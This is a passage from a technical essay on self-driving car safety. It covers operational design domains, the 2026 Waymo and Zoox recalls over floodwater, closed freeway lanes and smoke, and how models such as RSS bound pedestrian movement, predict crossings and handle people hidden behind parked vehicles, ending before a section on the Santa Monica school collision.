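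Detailed maps work well for features that change slowly, such as gradients, bends and dips where water collects, but roadworks can change several times a day. The US Department of Transportation has supported the Work Zone Data Exchange, a common format that road agencies can use to publish closures for software to read. The quality of the data depends on each agency, and on whether anyone updates the entry when a crew starts late or moves its cones. A car has good reason to expect a closure that the feed lists, but it still has to look for unlisted ones, because no agency can publish a crash or a police roadblock in advance.

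### Writing the conditions down

Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, consider a system that drives within its lane at up to 100 km/h. They find this description too general and suggest restricting the operational design domain to Gothenburg in the daytime, which still includes an icy January morning. They note that developers should ideally state every such condition at the start, but that many parameters affect the domain and there is no standard procedure for defining it.

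Omitting road and weather conditions from a specification matters because proofs depend on them. In Selvaraj and colleagues' example, a controller must make the car stop at or before a critical position, such as a traffic light. They call a combination of position and speed admissible if the controller can still guarantee this. The car's maximum braking appears in the proof as a symbol, so one proof covers many possible values, but someone still has to supply a value that is correct for the actual road. A car travelling at 50 km/h, forty metres from a zebra crossing, is in an admissible state on a wet road but not on ice, where no controller can stop it in time.

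Two standards, PAS 1883 (British Standards Institution, 2020) and ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), provide a common vocabulary for these conditions. Both sort conditions into scenery (such as road types, junctions and roadworks), environmental conditions (such as weather, light and particles in the air) and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the car's own speed). A developer can use these headings to state which conditions the system is designed for, ideally with limits a tester can check, such as rain up to a given number of millimetres per hour, because people may disagree about what counts as "moderate rain".

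The specification's author also has to decide how the car should treat unlisted conditions. If they count as permitted, the car will keep driving in conditions the author overlooked. If they count as excluded, the car has to stop whenever it meets something unfamiliar, which would happen often on city streets.

Excluding ice is also difficult because the car still has to detect it. Without a reliable ice sensor, the rule has to use a proxy, such as "no driving on a wet surface when the air is below 3 degrees". That rule will stop the car from driving on many evenings when there is no ice. It will also miss some ice, because a road surface can be colder than the air above it.

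### What the car must do at the boundary

The EU requires a car to detect the edge of its domain in advance and stop there, which suits conditions that change slowly. If rain gets heavier over ten minutes, the car has time to slow down, leave the main road and park. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state in which a crash is less likely than if the car kept driving.

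This doesn't work if the car detects the boundary only after crossing it. A car that reaches an icy stretch at 50 km/h is already outside its domain and may need 118 metres to stop. On the ice it can brake at only a quarter of the regulation's normal limit for such stops, which is 4 metres per second squared. The only protection is to slow down earlier, when ice is still only a possibility. A specification should therefore include rules for suspected conditions as well as confirmed ones.

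Stopping can also be dangerous, or block people who need to get through. After a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. A sudden storm could have a similar effect on a fleet whose cars all have the same weather limits. The operator has to plan for that, because it could happen even if every car follows its own rules correctly.

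The vocabulary of PAS 1883 includes flooding, roadworks and smoke. Each of these led to a recall of self-driving cars in the United States in 2026. The manufacturers' filings show that a specification can name a condition without ensuring that the car recognises it and responds correctly.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a creek (Ferrell, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*, 2026). Waymo told the US regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car had detected water it might not be able to cross, on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, and had continued at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles whose software might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

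The car had detected the water but lacked the right response to it. Slowing down makes sense when the problem is grip, and it follows from the stopping-distance formula. But it doesn't help when water is deep enough to carry the car away, a danger that no friction coefficient can express. The specification needs a separate condition for impassable water, with a duty to stop or turn back. It also has to account for uncertainty about depth, because a camera normally can't show how deep muddy water is.

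On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain as an interim remedy, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This was quick, but it relies on forecasts and maps to predict where water will collect. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the restrictions did not keep all of them out.

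Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. NHTSA replied that the company must describe that remedy in an amended report.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's next recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The filing lists 13 cases in which cars drove into construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix, Arizona, in April, when cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past the signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

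Waymo gave two causes, either or both of which could apply. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so a car might enter a closed lane to avoid one. Better sensors would help with the first problem, but the second requires deciding how bad entering a closed lane is compared with the alternatives. That depends partly on whether people are working there, which the car may not be able to detect.

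Elliot Slade, a passenger, described a similar incident in May to CBS News. He said there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Mistakes in a work zone are worse at higher speeds because workers have less time to get out of the way and the car needs more room to stop.

The software update made the car better at recognizing construction zones and raised their priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Icy roads need the same kind of rule, one that applies when the car only suspects the condition. Separately, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the new software.

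The fix did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. It also issued a second recall, for 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

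The 11 autumn incidents can't be compared directly with the 13 in the spring, because the fleet had grown and the reports don't give the number of freeway miles. The cars may have become better at recognising roadworks, but the recurrence shows that the first remedy didn't cover enough of the ways a lane can be closed.

In one of the November incidents, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco with a rolling roadblock, in which police vehicles drive slowly across the lanes. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder. To handle this case, the specification would have to define a closed lane by what people on the scene are doing as well as by signs and cones, since a list of planned roadworks would not have helped.

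### Smoke

Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, recalled its 105 vehicles in July because their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a single incident, on 20 June. Heavy smoke hid a fire scene that emergency crews had not yet marked off with cones. An empty Zoox car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out with guidance from a remote operator.

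Here the car misread the smoke and so missed what was behind it. Smoke limits what the sensors can detect, as a parked van does, but it is also evidence of a fire and of people working nearby. If the specification treated smoke only as poor visibility, the car would slow down, but it would keep out if smoke were treated as a sign of a possible emergency. Cones would have made the situation easier to recognise, but firefighters can't be expected to set up cones before they deal with the fire.

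Zoox first strengthened its procedures for keeping cars away from active fires. On 15 July it released software that better detects heavy smoke and emergency scenes. The company found no injuries and no other incident of this kind in its records. But it had only 105 cars, so its record is weak evidence of how often a larger fleet would have such incidents.

Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the recall, the top American vehicle-safety official had told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. A specification based only on collisions would miss this problem, because a car can stop in front of a fire engine without hitting anything.

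## How pedestrians move, and what a car may assume

A car can measure a pedestrian's position and speed but not what she will do next, so engineers use data on how other people have moved. From this data they can set bounds on what she could do in the next few seconds, such as a top speed and a maximum acceleration. They can also predict what she will probably do, such as keep walking along the pavement.

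If the sensors have located a pedestrian correctly and she stays within the assumed bounds on her movement, a car that keeps out of every place she could reach is guaranteed not to hit her. This guarantee doesn't depend on how likely each movement is. A prediction of her movement supports only a statement about frequencies, such as "the car avoids a collision in 99 encounters out of 100", and only if the people the car meets behave like the people in the data used for the prediction.

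Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, worked out a probabilistic guarantee for a car turning left at a junction without traffic lights. In each situation, their software calculates the best possible chance of avoiding a collision after braking hard, braking moderately, holding speed or accelerating. It rules out any action whose chance is below a threshold (0.99 in the paper's example), and a learning program chooses among the rest. The simulated pedestrian walks at 1 metre per second, varying randomly by up to 1 either way, so the guarantee does not cover someone running at 3 metres per second. The software is also given the pedestrian's route, which a real car has to guess. The researchers note that the result will hold on real roads only if the model is conservative.

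### The standing person and the runner

In RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set bounds on how pedestrians move, using the same definitions as for cars but with different numbers. Each pedestrian has a route, which either has priority over the cars or doesn't. The route is obvious at a zebra crossing but not on a residential street, so there the model limits how quickly a person can change direction and assumes that in an emergency she carries on in a straight line after her response time. Someone standing still could set off in any direction, so the model gives her a route along every straight line from where she stands.

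Suppose she stands in a residential street, can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, takes half a second to respond to the car and then slows down at 2 as well. The distance she might cover is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\cdot 0.5^2 + \frac{(2\cdot 0.5)^2}{2\cdot 2} = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 \text{ metres}$$

The pedestrian moves 25 centimetres before she responds, reaching a speed of 1 metre per second, and another 25 centimetres while she stops. An approaching car must therefore be able to stop outside a 50-centimetre radius around her. The paper compares her with the sprinter Usain Bolt, who accelerates at an estimated 3.09 metres per second squared. If she accelerated at that rate, the margin would be 98 centimetres.

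The margin is small because the model assumes that the pedestrian will stop too. A car at 50 km/h on the wet example street needs about four seconds to stop, and in that time a person who sets off without looking and walks at an ordinary pace covers more than 5 metres. RSS then relies on the car's duty to evade.

The paper's other example on a residential street is a person running at 10 km/h. Using the same values, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the area she might cover is roughly 15 metres long. The stopping formula gives only about 5 metres, with 1.6 metres covered before she responds and 3.6 metres while she slows down. To cover 15 metres, she would have to slow down at about 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2. The paper shows no calculation for the 15 metres, which may be a mistake or may depend on an unstated assumption.

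The difference affects who is responsible. Under RSS, a car should not enter the runner's path within this distance of her. If it entered beyond that distance and she ran into it, she would be responsible. She covers 5 metres in less than two seconds and 15 metres in more than five. With the smaller figure, a car could pull across her path 6 metres ahead of her without being responsible for a collision.

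On some roads the model assumes much less movement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold that where a road has a pavement, common sense may allow drivers not to worry that someone on it will suddenly run out. Cars then have priority and may drive past as if everyone on the pavement will stay there, though, as at a junction, they must still brake for someone who steps out at a safe distance. No measurement of walking speed enters into this assumption, which rests entirely on a view of what people ought to do. (Who should have priority at a crossing is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

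### What is reasonable to foresee

IEEE 2846, which Mobileye lists among the adopters of RSS, tries to standardise such assumptions. It defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022). The standard describes common situations, such as a pedestrian entering a crossing, perhaps against a red light. For each situation, it lists the quantities that a developer must bound, including the pedestrian's speed, rate of turning and response time, but it leaves the values as symbols.

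IEEE presented its 2846 standard as the only one that provides a framework for acceptable risk. That is generous, because the risk depends on the values chosen for the assumptions. In early 2022 IEEE knew of only two such assumptions in any regulation, both about cars. Germany allowed developers to assume that a vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared. A United Nations rule treated any braking by the system itself above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre.

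Measured speeds don't settle how fast a car should assume a pedestrian can move. A companion literature review found average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second at junctions and crossings, and one study recorded a jaywalker at 4.6. The highest figure is 12.4 metres per second (45 km/h), about the peak speed of the fastest sprinters. A bound of 12.4 would cover everybody, but the car would then have to treat people in back gardens as a danger. At 50 km/h on the wet example street, a car covers its stopping distance of 35 metres in 2.5 seconds, and in that time a pedestrian running at 12.4 metres per second could cover 31 metres.

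The word "credible" excludes sprinters. "Measurable" is harder to apply, because a large enough fleet will eventually record almost anything. *WG*, the web page of the IEEE working group behind the standard, lists a 2024 recommended practice for finding values for the bounds and a 2025 amendment that was awaiting publication. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, so developers have to allow for them separately.

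Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to derive the values from recorded traffic. They knew of no earlier attempt. They used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. A program treated each car in turn as the self-driving car, searched for the situations in the standard, and stored how the people nearby moved. They took the largest value found in each situation as the bound.

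Among 4,416 cases of a pedestrian beside a car's path, the highest sideways speed was 0.22 metres per second. These cases include only pedestrians whose paths never meet the car's. Someone who turns from the pavement and walks into the road is counted under the crossing situation instead. A car that relied on this maximum could pass very close to people, but there is no way to know in advance that a particular person will stay beside the road. A maximum also tends to rise with more video, and this one comes from only three hours.

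### Using traffic rules to shrink the reachable area

Reachable sets work for pedestrians too. *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules* (Koschi, Pek and colleagues, 2018) assumes by default that a person accelerates at no more than 0.6 metres per second squared and moves no faster than 2 metres per second, which is about where walking turns into running. If the sensors measure a higher value, the software raises the limit. Under the default limits, someone standing still could move up to 30 centimetres in one second and 2.7 metres in three. The software adds an allowance for the person's body and for measurement errors.

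Areas of this size soon cover the road from both pavements. The researchers therefore cut them down with four rules derived from the Vienna Convention:

- A pedestrian uses a crossing only when she has priority there.
- If she steps into the road elsewhere, she slows down at once and stops.
- If she crosses there anyway, she takes the shortest way, within a strip 2 metres wide.
- She does not walk along the road, except within a metre of its edge where there is no usable pavement.

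The software stops applying a rule to a pedestrian who breaks it or can no longer comply. *SPOT*, CommonRoad's prediction tool, does the same with its assumptions about other road users. Each dropped assumption enlarges the area the car must avoid.

In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian has just stepped into the road at 1.4 metres per second, and the software predicts that he will stop near the edge. Half a second later he has taken another step, so the software predicts that he will cross, but by then the car may have no safe options left. In another example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian enters a crossing against a red light. The car could have stopped from 45 km/h, but at 50 km/h it can avoid him only by swerving into the next lane, which may be occupied.

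The rules weaken the guarantee because they exclude forbidden movements from it until the car detects that a pedestrian is making one, and by then the car may be too close. Without the rules, the guarantee covers any movement within the limits on speed and acceleration.

Koschi and colleagues tested the limits on speed and acceleration against recordings, leaving out the traffic rules. The predicted areas contained every recorded position of 11 people filmed from a moving car and of 389 people on a street in Zurich. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, partly because the default limit of 0.6 metres per second squared came from the same Zurich recordings and so was bound to fit them fairly well. In the recordings from the car, the measured speeds were uncertain by up to 1.5 metres per second, which enlarges the predicted areas and makes them easier to stay inside. The test covered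 only people who were walking. Even if the 389 people were a fresh random sample, finding no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one person in 130.

Recorded behaviour can replace traffic rules in shrinking the area a pedestrian is assumed to be able to reach. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) groups past trajectories by type of behaviour and calculates a separate area for each type. On recordings of real pedestrians, these areas were smaller than one calculated from all the trajectories together. The paper reports that the method keeps its safety guarantees. In practice, that also requires the car to identify each person's type of behaviour correctly, and someone who seems to be waiting at a bus stop may be about to cross the road to catch a bus.

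### Why bounds cannot cover every case

A short calculation shows how much the choice of bound matters. Take a pedestrian who is 1 metre from the path of a passing car. If she sets off when the car is already too close to stop, the car avoids her only by getting past before she arrives. At a steady speed $v$, a car with response time $\rho$ and braking rate $b$ covers its stopping distance in $\rho + v/2b$ seconds. If she needs $t_p$ seconds to cover the metre, the highest safe speed is

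$$v = 2b\,(t_p - \rho)$$

The table uses a response time of half a second and the braking rates from the previous section, 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one. It leaves out the car's length and any acceleration before braking.

| What the car assumes about her | Time to cover 1 m | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still, may set off at 0.6 m/s² | 1.8 s | 67 km/h | 38 km/h |
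| Stands still, may set off at 2 m/s² | 1.0 s | 25 km/h | 14 km/h |
| Walks towards the road at 1.5 m/s and may not stop | 0.7 s | 8 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Jogs towards the road at 4 m/s and may not stop | 0.25 s | none | none |

The first two rows use the accelerations from Koschi's and Mobileye's papers. Both are defensible, yet on a dry road one allows the car to drive at the 50 km/h limit and the other holds it to half that. The lower rows restrict the car even more. Nearly everyone who walks towards the kerb stops there, but a car that allowed for every one of them carrying on would move at walking pace along a busy shopping street and could not pass the jogger at any speed.

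Chen and Jiang (2021), in *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a procedure for deciding how much behaviour to allow for. It starts with a very permissive model of the car's surroundings. If the car's software is safe in that model, the procedure stops. If not, it tries narrower models and gives experts concrete examples of the remaining failures. The case study is a car and one pedestrian at a junction with traffic lights. The experts still have to decide whether a real pedestrian would behave as in the example, but most people find that easier than judging whether an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared is reasonable.

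Human drivers pass the people in the lower rows because they expect those people to stop. To do the same, a self-driving car must predict whether they will stop.

### What the datasets record

Researchers train prediction models on two main types of recording, one of which is video from a car, with labels for what each pedestrian does. JAAD, released in 2017, has 346 short clips with labels for when people walk, stand, look towards the traffic and cross. PIE (2019) contains about six hours of driving in Toronto. It also includes the judgements of volunteers who watched the videos and were asked whether each pedestrian wanted to cross. This separates intention from action, since a person may want to cross and still wait for the car.

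Other datasets record positions on a map. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset and Argoverse 2 each cover six American cities. With Waymo, a model has to predict eight seconds of movement from one second of history, and with Argoverse 2, six seconds from five. *Snapshot* (Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) builds a pedestrian benchmark from Argoverse 2 because the usual pedestrian datasets often leave out traffic information.

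For *Multi-Class Trajectory Prediction in Urban Traffic Using the View-of-Delft Prediction Dataset*, Boekema, Martens and colleagues (2024) recorded traffic from a car in the Dutch city of Delft, where roads and bridges are narrow and people walk and cycle close to vehicles. Their dataset has 934 prediction cases for pedestrians, 347 for cyclists and 569 for vehicles. That is enough to show where a model trained elsewhere goes wrong, but the dataset contains few rare events.

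### How a model learns to predict

A crossing-intention model typically receives about half a second of video of one pedestrian, along with her position in the image, her posture and the speed of the car. It outputs a probability that she will cross within the next second or two. During training, the software compares each probability with what the person did and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many thousands of examples, the model gives a higher probability to people who face the road and lean forward than to people facing a shop window.

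A trajectory model takes a person's recent positions, and often the map and the movements of others nearby. It predicts one path, or several with a probability for each. Training reduces the distance between the predicted path and the real one.

The usual measure is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted and real positions over the whole forecast. The final displacement error counts only the last position. Uhlemann and colleagues reported that their model had a lower average error than the best earlier ones, and researchers regularly claim that new models lead these benchmarks. Many benchmarks accept six predicted paths and score only the one closest to the real path. A model can then score well by including one path into the road and five along the pavement, but the car has to choose a speed without knowing which of the six is right.

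### Why a low average error is not enough

In a hypothetical test, a model predicts that 1,000 people walking along a pavement will all keep walking along it. For 999 of them, the prediction is wrong by 30 centimetres on average. The other person turns into the road and ends up 3 metres from her predicted position. The average error over all 1,000 is 30.3 centimetres, and it would have been 30.0 if the model had predicted her position as well as the others'. A researcher trying to move up a leaderboard ranked by average error would gain more by improving the other 999 forecasts by half a centimetre each.

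Accuracy has the same problem as a measure of crossing-intention predictions. If one person in 1,000 steps out suddenly, a model that always predicts "will not cross" is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Dataset makers partly avoid this by choosing clips in which pedestrians and cars interact. But crossing is then far more common in the data than on an ordinary pavement, so a predicted probability of 20 per cent may not match how often people cross on real roads.

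The averages also ignore direction. An error of a metre along the pavement hardly matters, while the same error towards the road can decide whether the car should have braked. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (Herman, Wagner and colleagues, 2020), a study from the technology company Bosch, starts from the car's task instead. The researchers examined how human drivers and pedestrians interact on real roads, used this to derive suitable reactions for an automated vehicle, and then asked what a prediction must deliver. Under such an approach, a developer would count how often the prediction caused the car to brake too late or needlessly. Counting the late cases reliably would still take a great deal of data, because sudden movements are so rare.

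### People the data miss

Both approaches are less reliable for children. A running child can exceed 2 metres per second, and RSS's assumption that a pedestrian notices the car and stops is least reliable for a six-year-old chasing a ball. Predictions are no more reliable if the training data contain few children. The Aachen recordings were made on a university campus on weekdays, when few children are likely to be there.

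A wheelchair user may not fit the shape the software assumes. In the test on recordings from a car, Koschi and colleagues represented each pedestrian as a circle with a radius of 35 centimetres. An occupied wheelchair is often about 1.2 metres long, so the footrests can stick out of that circle by 25 centimetres. Their method accepts a larger radius, but the car can use one only if it recognises the wheelchair. The assumed speed can also be wrong, since British law allows some powered wheelchairs to travel at 8 mph (3.6 metres per second) on the road. Datasets often group wheelchair users with people on foot, so a developer can't easily check how well a model works for them. IEEE's literature review also found gaps in the data on vulnerable road users other than pedestrians and cyclists, and on different parts of the world.

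Groups cause problems mainly for predictions. Certad and colleagues treated every member of a group as a separate case. This is fine for physical limits, because walking in a group doesn't raise anyone's top speed. But people in groups follow each other. When the first one steps off the kerb, the others become much more likely to cross, including any who haven't looked. A model that predicts each person separately won't account for this.

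Someone looking at a phone has the same physical limits as anyone else but may respond much later. A person walking at a steady 1.4 metres per second who responds after half a second and slows down at 2 metres per second squared stops within 1.2 metres. If she takes two seconds to look up, she needs 3.3 metres. She also never glances at the traffic, so a prediction model lacks one of the best clues to what she will do. The model could learn from people with phones if the dataset labelled them, but it would also have to learn that many of them stop at the kerb without looking up.

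The limits on human speed and acceleration are much the same in every city, but learned probabilities and rules such as "she crosses by the shortest way" depend on local habit. In some cities people wait for a long gap in the traffic, while in others they walk out steadily and expect drivers to go around them. A model trained in Toronto or Phoenix could classify the first step of such a steady crossing as an emergency, or wrongly predict that the person will go back.

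A developer can combine the approaches by letting a prediction widen a bound but never narrow it. Koschi and colleagues suggest something like this for a child playing at the side of the road: a prediction program could switch off the assumption that she will keep to the pavement before she has broken any rule. If the program mistakes a short adult for a child, the car loses a few seconds. If it misses a child, the ordinary bounds still apply, so the car is no less safe than it would be without the program. Near a school at home time, many of the people on the pavement would trigger the wider bounds and the car would drive very slowly, which is reasonable there.

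## Pedestrians hidden from view, and the right speed

The bounds and predictions in the previous section apply only to pedestrians the sensors have located. On the example street, the parked van hides part of the pavement, so the car has to choose a speed without knowing whether anyone is there.

### Why the car cannot assume the worst

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduce the RSS rule on limited visibility with an excuse often heard after a crash, "but I couldn't see him". The usual answer is that the driver should have been more careful, and the rule is their attempt to define how careful. A fence or a parked van blocks a self-driving car's sensors much as it would block a driver's view, even though the car monitors the road constantly.

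The most cautious rule would treat every hidden spot as occupied by someone moving at the worst possible speed. The paper uses a junction to show that nobody could drive this way. A car is waiting to join a main road that is partly hidden by a building. However far its sensors can see along the road, a fast enough car from beyond that point could arrive before the turn is complete, so the waiting car could never go. Pedestrians create the same problem, because any parked van might hide the jogger described in the previous section, whom a car could not safely pass at any speed.

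### What RSS assumes about a hidden person

RSS therefore limits the worst case, using four definitions:

- **Exposure time** is the first moment when nothing blocks the line of sight between the car and another road user. From then on, the ordinary duties apply.
- **Unreasonable speed** concerns two road users who are hidden from each other until the situation is already dangerous. The situation counts as unreasonable if either of them moved at an average speed outside set limits between the start of the danger and the exposure time. Forward and sideways movement have separate limits, which depend on the location, the layout of the road and who has priority.
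- **Improper behaviour** makes a situation unreasonable if two road users could not have got into it while both responded properly and kept to physically plausible speeds and accelerations.
- **Proper response with occlusions** requires the car to allow for a road user in any hidden spot, moving at any speed, unless that would make the situation unreasonable under the definitions above. The car must also not create a situation of unreasonable speed itself.

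The speed limits solve the problem at the junction. If the waiting car may assume nobody on the main road is driving faster than, say, 70 km/h, it can edge forward until it sees far enough for that speed. The limits also allow a car to pass a parked bus without slowing much, because it may assume that no vehicle hidden by the bus is moving quickly sideways into its lane.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a child behind a parked car and let the approaching car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not cut in. This is the weakest part of the rule. A driver coming out of a side road knows that others can't see her and can slow down, but a six-year-old may not understand that the parked car hides her.

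Mobileye's public account of the rule, *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023), is more demanding. It describes an experienced driver who approaches a junction with a foot over the brake pedal and so avoids hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. A car that assumed hidden pedestrians stay where they are would have no reason to prepare to brake. The two accounts agree only if the assumed limit on a hidden pedestrian's sideways speed is above zero, and the paper gives no value for it. Since the paper sets higher limits for road users with priority, someone hidden beside the zebra crossing should get a higher limit than someone hidden 100 metres from it.

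The paper also extends its "utopia" result to hidden road users, claiming that there are still no collisions if everyone follows these definitions. But one step of the proof assumes that whatever blocks the view is another road user who is responding properly, which isn't true of a wall or an empty parked van. The gap can probably be repaired, because a car that plans for every speed within the limits has already planned for a hidden person who keeps to them. The repaired proof would still not cover a child who runs faster than the limit.

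### From a sight distance to a speed

Suppose someone may appear at a distance $d$ ahead, already in the car's path. If the car doesn't accelerate before braking, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

$$v = -b\rho + \sqrt{b^2\rho^2 + 2bd}$$

where $\rho$ is again the response time and $b$ the braking rate. The table uses half a second and 7 metres per second squared, for the example street when dry.

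| Distance at which a child appears | Highest speed for a stop | Impact speed if the car was travelling at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 20 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 10 m | 32 km/h | 44 km/h |
| 15 m | 41 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 20 m | 49 km/h | 11 km/h |

At 50 km/h, the car covers almost 7 metres before it starts to brake, so it cannot slow down before reaching a child who appears 5 metres ahead.

These distances are assumptions about what people will do, because a child can come out from behind the van even when the car is only 2 metres away. An engineer who plans for 10 metres has decided not to plan for anyone who steps out closer than that. If a child appeared 6 metres ahead of a car travelling at 32 km/h, the car would hit the child at about 27 km/h.

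A car can also gain time by moving away from the van, because anyone who steps out then takes longer to reach the car's path. For a person who walks out at 1.5 metres per second, the formula from the previous section gives a highest safe speed on a dry road of 8 km/h when the car's path is 1 metre from the van, 25 km/h at 1.5 metres and 42 km/h at 2 metres. For a child running at 3 metres per second, it is only 8 km/h even at 2 metres. A specification that sets only a speed therefore omits a second way to reduce the risk, although oncoming traffic on a narrow street may leave no room to move over.

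### What should set the assumed distance

The Vienna Convention requires drivers to be able to stop within their range of forward vision and short of any foreseeable obstruction. This works well in fog or before a blind bend, where the driver can't see the road itself. When a van hides the pavement but the car's own lane is visible for a long way, the speed it requires depends on whether a child stepping out is a "foreseeable obstruction". German law is stricter about children, older people and people who need help, and requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake to avoid endangering them. But this is of limited use to a programmer when the car can't detect whether a child is there.

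Local data can help with that, since schools publish their hours and maps show where schools and playgrounds are. A developer could assume 5 metres beside a school at drop-off time and 10 metres there on a Sunday. Passing a 50-metre row of parked vehicles at 20 km/h instead of 32 adds only about three seconds. Local data are less helpful for places without a timetable, such as a street where children play after dinner. If a fleet has recorded no child stepping out there, it may have passed only when no children were playing.

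According to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, school districts in Atlanta and Austin have asked Waymo not to offer rides during pick-up and drop-off hours, which is a stricter rule than a lower speed. The districts are complaining about cars that fail to stop for school buses. The restriction would also keep the cars away from most children getting out of vehicles at the school gate, but it would not address the danger from the parked van at other times.

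A developer could also copy how fast people drive past parked vans. That speed would fit in with traffic, but drivers who pass too fast usually do so without harm because most vans hide nobody. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor quoted by KQED, says that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many people driving in school zones. Copying those people would make the cars' driving worse. Human speeds are better used to check whether a cautious speed is workable than to choose the speed.

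### How planning software can handle hidden people

Planning software can apply such assumptions by placing phantom pedestrians, or imaginary people, at the edges of hidden areas. It treats each phantom like a visible pedestrian and keeps the car able to stop before entering the phantom's reachable set.

The software can remove some phantoms by remembering what the sensors detected earlier. If the sensors detected one second ago that the space behind the van was empty and the nearest person was 8 metres away, nobody running at a normal speed can have reached it yet. This lets the car drive faster without giving up the guarantee, provided that the sensors covered the whole space. Remembering earlier detections doesn't help with people getting out of a vehicle, because they were inside it the whole time.

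Another approach gives each phantom a probability and weighs the expected harm against the delay. The car then does not have to crawl past every van, but the planner needs an estimate of how often people step out, and a rate that looks negligible for one car can matter for a fleet. If a child stepped out too late for the car to stop in one of every million passes, this would happen about once a day in a fleet that passed a million parked vehicles daily. Choosing an acceptable rate involves the same judgement as choosing between 5 and 10 metres.

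### The Santa Monica collision

The crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 involved most of these questions. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and from a school surveillance camera. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the federal agency that looks for the probable cause of serious transport accidents.)

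At about 8.30 in the morning, the Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left into 24th Street and drove north with nobody aboard. The day was clear and the road was dry. In the oncoming lane, on the car's left, five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign at the corner. A nine-year-old girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle, on the far side from the Waymo car. She went towards the front of that vehicle and quickly crossed the road through the gap between it and the large SUV ahead.

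The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The car stopped almost immediately, and a remote Waymo employee called the emergency services.

In January, NHTSA had described the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB reported that it was in a queue. A specification with a rule only for parked vehicles would not have covered it, but a driver who knew the school might expect children to jump out from a queue of vehicles at drop-off time.

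Santa Monica police said the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Under RSS, if cars have priority on that road, the car could assume that a hidden pedestrian would not run out. If it then did what it could to avoid her, it would not be responsible, and the nine-year-old would have caused an unreasonable situation. This reasoning doesn't answer NHTSA's question about "appropriate caution", which concerns what the car should have done before anyone was visible.

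### Whether the car should have been slower

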